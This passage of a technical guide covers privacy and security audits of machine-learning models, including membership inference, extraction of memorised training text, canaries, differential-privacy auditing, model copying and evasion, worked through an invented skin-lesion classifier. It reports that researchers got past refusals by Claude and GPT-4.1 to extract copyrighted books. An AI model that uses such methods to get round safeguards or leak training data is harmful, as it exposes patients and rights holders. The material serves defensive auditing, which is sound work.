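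The thresholds caused much of the uncertainty in the last column. An attacker who aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% got 0.033% on average with the second kind of network, and the result varied greatly from one network to another. The auditor can set the threshold exactly because they know the true members. The audit report should give both results, because an outsider's flags may be much less reliable than the auditor's.

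Jebreel and colleagues also found that dividing the loss on new images by the loss on training images gives a quick warning sign without running an attack. The ratio was 71 for the first network and 1.9 for the second. The first network's accuracy was only about six points lower on new images than on training images, so a company that checked only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

They then trained everything again 12 times with different random seeds and flagged members at the strict threshold each time. Together, the runs flagged 4,833 different images, but only 367 of these were flagged in all 12. The lesion company therefore can't run LiRA once, delete the photographs it flags and assume that the remaining patients are safe. LiRA's ranking of the images was more stable. An auditor looking for the most exposed patients should take a larger group from the top of the ranking,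 or combine several runs.

A low average can also make a defence look better than it is. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examines five defences without a mathematical guarantee. Their inventors had averaged the results over all records and often used weak attacks. Aerni and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence and measured the leakage for the most vulnerable records, which the original tests had understated about tenfold. None of the five defences did as well as carefully tuned training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record.

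For the lesion classifier, the most exposed patients are probably those with rare conditions or unusual-looking skin, because the network has few similar photographs to learn from and may memorise them. The auditor should report results for these groups separately, because a defence that protects 990 out of 1,000 photographs, all of ordinary moles, has still failed if the other ten show the patients whom identification would harm most.

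### Choosing fair non-members

The auditor should also choose non-members from the same hospitals and years as the members. If all the non-members came from a public collection instead, a program could separate the two groups by the type of camera without using the classifier.

The auditor should also split the records by patient, so that no patient has records among both the members and the non-members. If the company trained on one photograph of a mole and the auditor uses another photograph of it as a non-member, the classifier may respond to it as it would to a training image. The auditor would then count a false positive, although the test had correctly revealed that the patient was in the training data.

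Poorly chosen comparison texts can make the results of membership inference on language models misleading. *SoK* (2024), a review of this research, describes two influential studies that reported AUCs of up to 0.8. Their likely members came from well-known public datasets, and their non-members came from texts published after the model's training data ended. The two groups therefore differed in date as well as membership, so an attack could tell them apart by date alone. For example, a text that mentions a 2023 election can't have been in data collected in 2020.

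In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr separated texts supposedly in the training data from texts outside it using only the texts themselves, without querying the model, and did better than the published attacks. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that the model leaks. An auditor can run the same check by training a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart without access to the audited model. If the classifier succeeds, the groups are not comparable and the auditor has to choose new ones.

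### Language models

Early attacks on language models did little better than guessing when evaluated on fair test sets. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found AUCs close to 0.5 in most cases. It gives two main reasons: the models saw most training texts only about once among a huge number of others, and texts outside the training data often share wording with texts in it. For example, a news report may be absent from the training data while dozens of articles that quote it are present.

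None of the five attacks used LiRA's large sets of shadow models, so they might have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack. For models trained on a single pass through a typical amount of text, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Strong attacks therefore work on language models, but not very well under ordinary training conditions.

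Models were easier to attack when they had trained on the same data repeatedly. For a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. Texts used late in training also tended to be easier to identify. If the lesion company fine-tuned its chat assistant on a few thousand clinic letters, it would probably train on them several times at the end, so the auditor should test those letters first.

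Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of one model's training set. Of these, 713 were members, compared with half of all the candidates. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, and the attack had the same true and false positive rates, about 2.4% of the texts it flagged would have been members. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with a realistic number of attempts, so a text can be identifiable as a member without being recoverable from the model.

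The largest of these models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial ones, and nobody outside the leading companies could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model. Newer attacks look for signals that take less computation to collect. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses a model's attention, the internal numbers that determine how much each token influences the others. Auditors can use this method only if they have white-box access, which a customer who sees only text lacks. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) describes an attack that needs only black-box access, but acknowledges that membership signals are hard to isolate because members and non-members overlap so much.

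### Why a flag is not proof

Writers and artists have sued AI companies for training on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference can't prove such claims. To convince a judge, a writer has to show that a model trained without their book would be very unlikely to behave as the company's model does. Measuring that probability means training the same model many times without the book. The writer doesn't have the rest of the training data, and even the company could hardly afford to do it.

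Researchers have proposed three ways around this problem, but Zhang and colleagues reject all of them as general solutions. The first estimates the false positive rate on texts published after the training data ended, which repeats the mistake in the flawed test sets. The second compares texts from just before and just after that date. This makes the groups more alike, but the results don't apply to older books, and the company may have collected the author's work long before the official date.

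The third approach compares the published text with drafts that the author kept private. An author might show that the model predicts the final version much better than the drafts. But a final version usually differs in quality from a draft, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could just as well have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages that use the name.

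Supporters of the third approach can reply that it tests many texts together, so that weak signals add up to a strong one. This helps when the problem is chance variation in single texts, but if every published text has the same advantage over its draft, more data only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The argument doesn't invalidate the audit of the lesion classifier, because the auditor has the list of training photographs and can measure the false positive rate by training copies of the classifier with and without each one. Zhang and colleagues accept that such tests are sound when the tester controls the data. A patient who suspects that her hospital shared her photograph has only that photograph and a percentage, so she would do better to ask for the hospital's records than to rely on a ratio of 20.

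The company might also be able to produce evidence against her. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how a model's owner can construct a training record that omits the disputed example but leads to nearly the same weights. The method worked on small image classifiers. Such a false record could defeat a true accusation, so an auditor should check the company's training logs against the hospitals' records of what they sent.

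Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would convincingly show a model was trained on someone's data. Before publishing the data, its owner can plant random strings in it or watermark the text, then later test the model for traces of either. The owner can also get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage that it would be extremely unlikely to produce by chance. Only this third method works for data that is already public.

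## Testing what a model has memorised and bounding the leak

If the lesion company fine-tunes its chat assistant on clinic letters and the assistant then writes out a real patient's letter, the auditor can show the leak without a likelihood ratio. The auditor therefore tries to extract training records from the model, then looks for a limit on what a better attack could recover.

### A typical record or a real one

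Model inversion searches for an input that would produce a given answer from a model. An attacker with the lesion classifier's weights could start from a grey image and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the "malignant" logit, as PGD does but with no limit on the change. With extra rules to keep the image natural, the result might look like a melanoma. It would combine features of many melanomas and need not resemble any one patient's.

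The harm depends on what a class contains. A face-recognition model may have one class per person, so a typical image of a class is a likeness of that person, even if it matches none of the training photographs. In a model that classifies medical images, a typical image of the class "malignant" identifies nobody. An attacker can recover a particular patient's photograph only if the classifier has memorised it. The reconstructions from two-class networks mentioned at the start show that such memorisation can happen.

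The auditor can tell a leaked photograph from a generic mole by comparing each reconstruction with the training photographs and with an equal number of similar photographs that the company held back from training. If the closest training photograph resembles the reconstruction no more than the closest held-back one does, the attack has probably produced a generic mole. If the reconstruction shares a stray hair or a ruler mark with one training photograph, that patient's record has leaked.

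### Completing a training text

The standard test for language models prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (roughly 38 words). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extraction, which means getting the text out of the model, from memorisation, which means that the text is in the weights, whether or not anyone has extracted it.

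One prompt gives only a yes or no, and if the model picks tokens at random, the answer may differ next time. An auditor who can see the log probabilities can calculate the chance of an exact match instead, by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If each correct token has a probability of 90%, *p* is still only about 0.5%. For text that the model hasn't memorised, *p* is usually far smaller. A text with a *p* of 1% needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and the auditor can calculate this without generating any of them.

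Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *PrivacyGuard* on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, using the open model Pythia-12B. When the model always took the likeliest token, it completed 4.5% of the emails exactly. With random sampling, 1.4% of the emails had a better than even chance of appearing in one attempt, and 6.8% had a chance above 1%. An auditor who ran only the likeliest-token test would have missed at least a third of the emails that someone could probably recover within a few hundred tries.

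A test on clinic letters needs a control, because many letters contain stock phrases that any model could complete. The auditor should run the same test on letters that the company kept out of training and count only the difference between the two results.

### Whole books in published weights

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to 200 books and 14 models with published weights. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, calculated *p* for each passage, and counted it as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several of the models had trained on. The researchers sampled half of the books at random and chose the other half themselves.

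Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but the exceptions were extreme. This table gives the share of two novels that the models could reproduce in 50-token pieces:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *p* at least 1% | The same, *p* at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
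| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated almost the entire book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Averages hide such cases, as they do with membership inference. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. An auditor who sampled passages from all the clinic letters could report a tiny rate even if one patient's letters were fully recoverable.

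The controls give good reason to trust the positive results. In a novel published after the Llama models were trained, every passage had a *p* below 0.0000000000001%, except the copyright notice and popular quotations. Negative results are less reliable because short prompts can miss memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

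### Commercial services and their filters

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they answer prompts instead of continuing them, and their developers train them not to recite protected text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four services in August and September 2025. They gave each service a short opening passage, kept asking for more text until the service stopped or the budget ran out, and compared the output with the book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

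Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run about $2.44. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards, but Gemini and Grok complied. The percentages can't be used to rank the services because the settings differed. Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, and the researchers recovered nothing from a control novel published in July 2025. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the figures may not apply to current services.

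GPT-4.1 also wrote scenes with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones*, but none of its text counted as extracted because it did not repeat the book's wording.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the model may still contain the later chapters. A refusal, or a filter that blocks replies matching known training text, changes what customers see but leaves the memorised text in the weights. Someone who steals the model file can run it without the filter. A filter that looks for exact matches may also let through a patient's letter with a few words changed.

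The auditor should therefore run the completion test on the model both with and without its filters. The unfiltered result also matters legally, because the EDPB's test for anonymity covers extraction directly from the model as well as through queries. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that memorised text in a model can itself infringe copyright.

### Planting secrets before training

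When a completion test targets a phone number or a password, the auditor can't easily tell how surprising a correct answer is. To solve this problem, the auditor adds a made-up record, called a canary, to the training data. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to earlier work by Carlini and colleagues.

Suppose the auditor adds the sentence "The clinic's access code is" to the letters, followed by a random nine-digit number. After training, the auditor ranks all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model gives each as the ending. The exposure of the canary is

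exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

If the real number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. A model that had learned nothing about the number would rank it first only one time in a billion, so the auditor can rule out a lucky guess. If the number ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20 bits, and an attacker who tried the most likely numbers in order would find it within 1,000 guesses.

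Ranking a billion numbers may take too much computation, so the auditor can instead compare the real number with 10,000 others chosen at random. If it ranks above all of them, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of the other numbers rank above it, which means an exposure of at least 11.7 bits.

The choice of canary affects what the result means. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) explains that strange canaries produce the strongest signal and so come closest to the worst case, while canaries that resemble real records may reassure ordinary users more. Repeating a canary measures the risk to secrets that several records share. An auditor of the clinic letters could plant some codes once and others ten times, since a patient with a long illness may appear in many letters.

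Canaries also work for the lesion classifier, even though it can't generate text. The auditor can add artificial photographs with random labels and use membership inference to detect them. Either way, the auditor has to plant the canaries before training, so this method doesn't work on a model that has already been trained.

### Limiting the influence of one record

All these tests can find a leak, but none can prove that there isn't one. Differential privacy provides a proof by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let *M* be the training process, *D* a set of records, and *D*′ the same set with one patient's record added or removed. The process is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results

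P[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

With ε and δ both at zero, including the record makes no difference. With ε at 1 and δ at zero, including the record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A small δ allows for rare results that exceed this limit. The limit also covers anything anyone later does with the weights, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Ordinary training offers no such limit, because a photograph of a very unusual mole can have a huge gradient and pull the weights strongly towards itself. The usual private method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

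1. Pick a random batch, including each photograph with a small fixed probability.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each photograph in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length *c*. If *c* is 1 and the unusual mole's gradient has length 5, divide it by 5.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise to every entry, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*c*.
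5. Update the weights with the noisy total.

One photograph can now change the total by at most *c*, and noise of a similar size hides most of that change. Each step still leaks a little, so the company has to add up the leakage over the whole run. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a simple way to do this. For ℓ steps, with each photograph having a probability *q* of being in a batch, calculate

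*R* = ℓ · ln(1 + *q*²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

Then no attack can tell whether a given record was in the training data more often than

½ + ½ √((e^*R* − 1) / (e^*R* + 3))

of the time, if both cases were equally likely beforehand. With 1,000 steps, *q* at 1% and σ at 1, the limit is about 61%. Doubling the noise lowers it to about 54%. The limit applies to every patient, including the one with the unusual mole.

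### Turning an attack into a bound

The definition also gives the auditor a way to check a claimed ε. Take *S* to be all the trained models for which a membership test flags a particular patient. If the patient's record was in the training data, the probability of a result in *S* is the test's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

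true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

The threat model for the lesion classifier allows an attack to flag at most 2% of patients when it wrongly flags 1% of non-patients. With a negligible δ, an ε of ln 2, or about 0.7, would guarantee that limit. An ε of 2 would allow the attack to flag up to 7.4% of patients, and an ε of 8 would allow it to flag all of them.

Rearranged, the same inequality turns the results of an attack into a minimum for ε:

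ε ≥ ln( (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate )

Suppose a test flags 200 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members, and δ is negligible. The observed rates are 2% and 0.1%, which imply that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. But with only ten false positives, the non-member rate could be off by chance. The 95% intervals run from about 1.7% to 2.3% for members and from 0.05% to 0.18% for non-members. Using the lower end for members and the upper end for non-members, the auditor can claim only that ε is at least about 2.2.

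If the company had claimed a proven ε of 2, this result would mean the proof or the code was wrong. *UniAud* (2025) notes that the guarantee depends on random batches, shortened gradients and added noise, and that a mistake in any of them can increase the leak. For example, a programmer might shorten the batch's average gradient instead of each photograph's gradient. The program would still run normally, and the weights would look no different.

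The definition compares training runs with and without one record, but the auditor in the example tested 20,000 records on a single model. Results for records in the same model can depend on one another, so the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow. Testing the definition directly would require training the model hundreds of times.

### Auditing in one training run

Steinke and colleagues found a valid way to do the audit with one run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor scores the canaries, guesses that those with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest. If δ is zero, the probability of guessing a coin flip correctly is at most

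e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for an ε of 1 and 88% for an ε of 2. Steinke and colleagues proved that, because the coin flips are independent, many canaries in one run are almost as informative as the same number of separate runs.

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 98 right. If that accuracy is treated as exact, ε is at least ln(98/2), or 3.9. Allowing for sampling error, ε is at least 2.7 with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, getting all 100 guesses right would give a lower bound of only 3.5, and getting all 1,000 right in a larger audit would give 5.8. A small audit therefore can't show that ε is large, however badly the model leaks.

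In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven ε of 4, the method measured an ε of at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%. Part of the gap between 1.8 and 4 arises because the calculation has to cover every possible training process, including one that reveals each coin flip as often as the definition allows, which DP-SGD doesn't do. *UniAud* adds that these audits lose power as the number of canaries grows.

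Later methods use what the auditor knows about the noise. Agrawal and colleagues keep each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. The score adds up noise from many training steps, so it roughly follows a bell curve, and the auditor can calculate ε from the difference between the curves for included and excluded canaries. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven ε of 8, their method measured about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for an intermediate method and 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues' original. The gain depends on white-box access to the noisy gradient at every step, which few outside auditors get.

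PrivacyGuard, the free toolkit that Melis and colleagues at Meta released in October 2025, includes LiRA, RMIA, text extraction and the intermediate audit method. Auditors should treat its simpler "empirical epsilon" calculation with care, because it reports the highest upper end of the 95% intervals at different thresholds, whereas a cautious minimum would use a lower end. In one of the toolkit's own tests, with RMIA, an interval ran from −0.75 to 1.76. This is consistent with no leak, but an auditor who reported the upper end would claim an ε of 1.76.

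An auditor who arrives after training can't randomly choose which texts the model is trained on. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) instead uses texts already known to be members or non-members of the training set. The two groups may differ in date as well as membership, as in the flawed language-model tests described earlier. To correct for this, the method estimates how likely each text is to be a member from its content alone, and counts as leakage only what the model reveals beyond that. When the two groups overlap little in content, little evidence is left.

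### What private training costs

Google's VaultGemma is the best example of a language model trained privately from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it has 1 billion parameters, an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Three of its benchmark results, in per cent, show the cost:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
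| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google's researchers say VaultGemma is comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of Gemma 2, which predates Gemma 3.

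Private training also needs more computation. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so in a larger batch it is smaller relative to the summed gradients. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that calculating a separate gradient for each example also takes much more memory and time.

Google found no memorised text in the differentially private model when it ran the 50-token completion test on about a million training samples, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some. However, the guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or document, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the guaranteed ε rises from 2 to 14. The guarantee then allows those copies to change the probability of an output by a factor of e¹⁴,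 or about 1.2 million, which is too loose a limit to offer much protection.

Private models also make more factual mistakes. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the text it generated. For articles about recent AI products, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at an ε of 8 had apparently taught it nothing useful about them. VaultGemma also did worse than the ordinary Gemma models. A clinic would have to weigh these errors against the privacy gain, since an invented biopsy result could do more harm than a leaked letter.

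No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by December 2026. A 2026 talk by McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, covers private fine-tuning, which takes less compute because it starts from an ordinary model. This could protect the lesion company's clinic letters, but not anything the original model had already memorised. *VaultGemma* warns that calling a model fine-tuned this way "private" can create a false sense of security.

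### Why a low measurement is no guarantee

A proof gives the highest value ε could have, and an audit gives the lowest value consistent with the attack's success. The true value may be anywhere between them. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) claims an ε of 1, and the highest value its audit measured was 0.131. The training may leak that little, or the attack may have been too weak to find more.

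The CIFAR-10 results with a proven ε of 8 show how much the measured ε depends on the attack. For the same kind of training, an auditor using the 2023 method would have reported 3.3, and one using the 2026 method 6.7. These values correspond to ratios of true to false positive rates of 27 and about 810. An auditor who flagged records at random would measure zero for any model, even one that reproduced patients' letters on request.

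Canaries can also give a misleading result. If the auditor plants artificial photographs of ordinary moles, the result is weak evidence about the leak for a patient with a rare condition, whose photograph the classifier may have memorised much more thoroughly. A proven ε bounds the leak for that patient too, but the lesion company has no proven ε because it trained its classifier without noise. A measured ε of 0.1 would therefore not rule out a much larger leak.

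## Combining the results into an audit finding

An audit of the lesion classifier gives separate results for fooling it, copying it and identifying its patients, but an attacker can combine all three attacks. Suppose the classifier had passed every test. With 600 queries per photograph, an attacker could get only 4% of benign photographs classified as malignant, and the best copy was 16 percentage points less accurate than the original. That copy would be hard to sell, but a dishonest clinic could still use it to prepare altered photographs meant to fool the real service.

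The figures from the invented audit show why a clinic might attack the service through a copy. The queries for a direct attack can use up the insurer's whole €300 payment. An attack through a copy costs €10,000 once and then €0.50 per photograph, and it worked on 32% of benign photographs. The clinic would therefore gain about €95 per photograph on average and recover the cost of the copy after about 105 photographs.

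Security researchers have reported a real weakness of this kind in Proofpoint's email protection, where an attacker could use model extraction to get past the spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, identified no other entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, as of September 2022, that discussed a flaw in a machine-learning model.

### How one attack helps another

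Someone who searches for adversarial examples usually throws away most of the queries and answers, which would be useful for training a copy of the model. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* that two attackers with different goals could therefore sell each other data or share the cost of queries. They reviewed earlier work on such combinations of attacks and tested five new ones. In the table, "reconstruction" means recovering training images from a model, and a 50% score for guessing the make-up of the training data is no better than chance.

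| First attack | Second attack | Result without help | Result with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Guessing whether 45% or 55% of the training faces were men | 70% right | 98 to 99% right |
| Reconstruction | Guessing a similar share, with options further apart | 63% right | 88% right |
| Reconstruction | Inferring a person's sex from a model that detects smiles | AUC 0.69 | AUC 0.74 |
| Reconstruction | Membership inference at a 1% false positive rate | 1.5% of members flagged | 3.5% at best |
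| Poisoning | Copying a CIFAR-10 classifier | Copy 86% accurate | Copy 79% accurate |

The first row matters most for the lesion company, because the attacker needed only black-box access. For example, a competitor with a copy of the model might work out what share of the training photographs show dark skin. The reconstruction results assume an attacker who can see the model's internal values, which clinics can't. The gain in membership inference was also small and shrank when the attacker used more reconstructed images.

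Poisoning lowered the original model's accuracy from 87% to 78%, so the copy in the last row was still about as accurate as the model it imitated. Duddu, He and colleagues nevertheless conclude from that row that poisoning makes copying less effective.

An evasion test can also reveal whether an image was in the training data. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, counted how many steps an attack needed to fool a network on each image and found that training images usually needed more. On one CIFAR-100 network, this count gave an AUC of 0.89, about the same as modified entropy. An auditor who has already logged evasion attacks on both training images and other images can run this test with almost no extra work.

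### What explanations give away

Suppose the lesion company adds a heat map that shows which parts of a photograph influenced the answer. Clinics might find it useful, but some heat maps are little more than the gradient of the score. For a linear model with

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

the gradient with respect to *x* is *w*, so a single explanation reveals every weight except the constant *b*. The lesion classifier isn't linear, but a raw gradient would still give the clinic 150,528 numbers per query instead of one percentage. The clinic could use them to run PGD on the live service, with one query per step.

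*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. Attackers have also reconstructed some decision trees exactly using another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which gives a similar input that would have received a different answer.

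The evidence on membership inference is more mixed. One attack that used counterfactuals flagged 5.13% of members at a 1% false positive rate on a credit dataset, but did little better than guessing in several other settings. Another attack used heat maps and had an AUC above 0.9, but a version without explanations also did much better than older methods. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation, while keeping its budget and data the same.

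Explanations can also expose patients whose photographs were never in the training data. If someone intercepts a clinic's emailed report containing a detailed heat map, the map may help them reconstruct the photograph. Limiting queries would not prevent this, so the company should protect the heat map as it would the photograph. Removing heat maps from the service would not stop every attack, because an attacker can generate explanations from a copy of the model.

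### Defences that conflict

A defence against one attack can make another easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six ways of training robust networks and found that all six made it easier to tell whether an example was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the best attack did this correctly 57% of the time for an ordinary network and 76% for one with adversarial training. The robust network withstood PGD attacks on 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones, so an attacker could test whether an image was in the training data by altering it and checking whether the network's confidence stayed high.

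Later work suggests this isn't inevitable. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved for a simple linear model that adversarial training can either increase or reduce overfitting, depending on the size of the permitted changes and the amount of training data. He found the same pattern on image datasets.

*DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) reports that LiRA flagged 20% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. This is a serious leak, but the paper didn't test an undefended network, so we can't tell how much of it adversarial training caused. Adding the noise and gradient limits of differential privacy cut the network's ordinary accuracy from 81% to 39%, even though the noise was far too weak to give a useful guarantee. The paper's own method, which penalises uneven losses across the training images,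 reduced the share of members flagged to 12% and lowered accuracy by about one point, but it has no proof of privacy.

Defences can also disable each other. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) give two reasons in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*: a later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on, or overwrite the earlier one's changes. For example, a watermark that works as a backdoor may disappear under adversarial training, which suppresses backdoors. Fingerprints made from adversarial examples also fail on robust networks, but one type, based on traces of the original model's training data, still works.

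In tests of 30 new combinations of defences, checking for the two causes of conflict predicted compatibility with a balanced accuracy of 86%. Assuming that two defences are compatible if one acts during training and the other afterwards, as engineers might, gave 36%, where guessing would give 50%. The check is accurate enough for choosing which combinations to try, but the auditor still has to test the one the company picks.

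Suppose the lesion company adds adversarial training and the auditor repeats all the tests, with these invented results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 90% | 84% |
| Benign photographs turned "malignant" through a copy | 32% | 11% |
| Accuracy gap between the original and the best copy | 11 points | 7 points |
| Patients flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate | 1% | 3% |

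If the company had repeated only the evasion test, it would have seen a large improvement and missed the increased privacy leak. The copy's accuracy fell from 79% to 77%, but the original's fell further, so the copy is now a closer competitor.

The auditor has to train a new copy and build new attacks for this retest. Sending the old altered photographs again would show only that the new network resists attacks made for the old one. Using the same 400 originals makes the comparison fairer, but the auditor should add some new photographs in case the company tuned the network to the old set.

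### A complete finding

An audit finding should let a reader see what the auditor tried and let another auditor repeat it. This one uses the invented results from before the company added adversarial training:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | A clinic that alters its photographs can turn at most 5% of benign ones "malignant" |
| System | The live service from 2 to 13 November 2026, with its rounding filter on; the appendix gives the hashes of the weights and code |
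| Access | Labels and whole-number percentages, as any subscriber sees them |
| Attacker's budget | 20,000 queries, costing €10,000, to train a copy; one query per photograph after that; changes of up to 8 per pixel value |
| Method | 100 steps of PGD on the copy, for 400 benign photographs of different patients, which the auditor chose before the test |
| Result | 128 of 400 changed to "malignant", or 32% (95% confidence interval 27% to 37%); the service **does not meet** the criterion |
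| Comparison | 1,000 random changes per photograph succeeded on 8 of the 400, or 2%; the service called another 40 "malignant" without any change |
| Harm | Patients could have needless operations at an insurer's expense; the attack pays for itself after about 105 photographs |
| Severity | High |
| Not covered | Malignant photographs changed to "benign"; cropping and blurring |
| Lapses | When the weights, image-processing code or outputs change, or on 13 November 2027 |

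The confidence interval reflects only the choice of photographs. A copy trained from different random starting weights might fool the service more or less often, so a careful auditor would train several copies and report the range of success rates.

Jebreel and Sánchez found that the list of vulnerable patients changes between training runs, so a privacy finding should give the share of patients flagged in each run instead of a single list.

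### "Broken", "not broken" and "proved"

These three results need different wording because different events can make them wrong or out of date.

| Result | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | "The auditor turned 128 of 400 benign photographs 'malignant' for €10,200." | A change to the system |
| Not broken within this budget | "In 300 independent attempts with this prompt, the assistant never revealed another clinic's results. The success rate is probably below 1%." | A change to the system or a better attack |
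| Proved for this set of inputs | "For 12 of the 400 photographs, no change of up to 8 per pixel value alters the label, assuming exact arithmetic." | A change to the weights, or an error in the verifier or its assumptions |

The middle result covers 300 failed attempts with one prompt, so summarizing it as "The assistant resists prompt injection" would wrongly extend it to every attacker. Summarizing the bottom result as "The classifier is certified robust" would be just as misleading, because the verifier proved nothing about the other 388 photographs.

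### Rating the severity

Companies usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, the most used version in 2024 according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), an auditor could score the attack in the finding like this:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.835

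impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595

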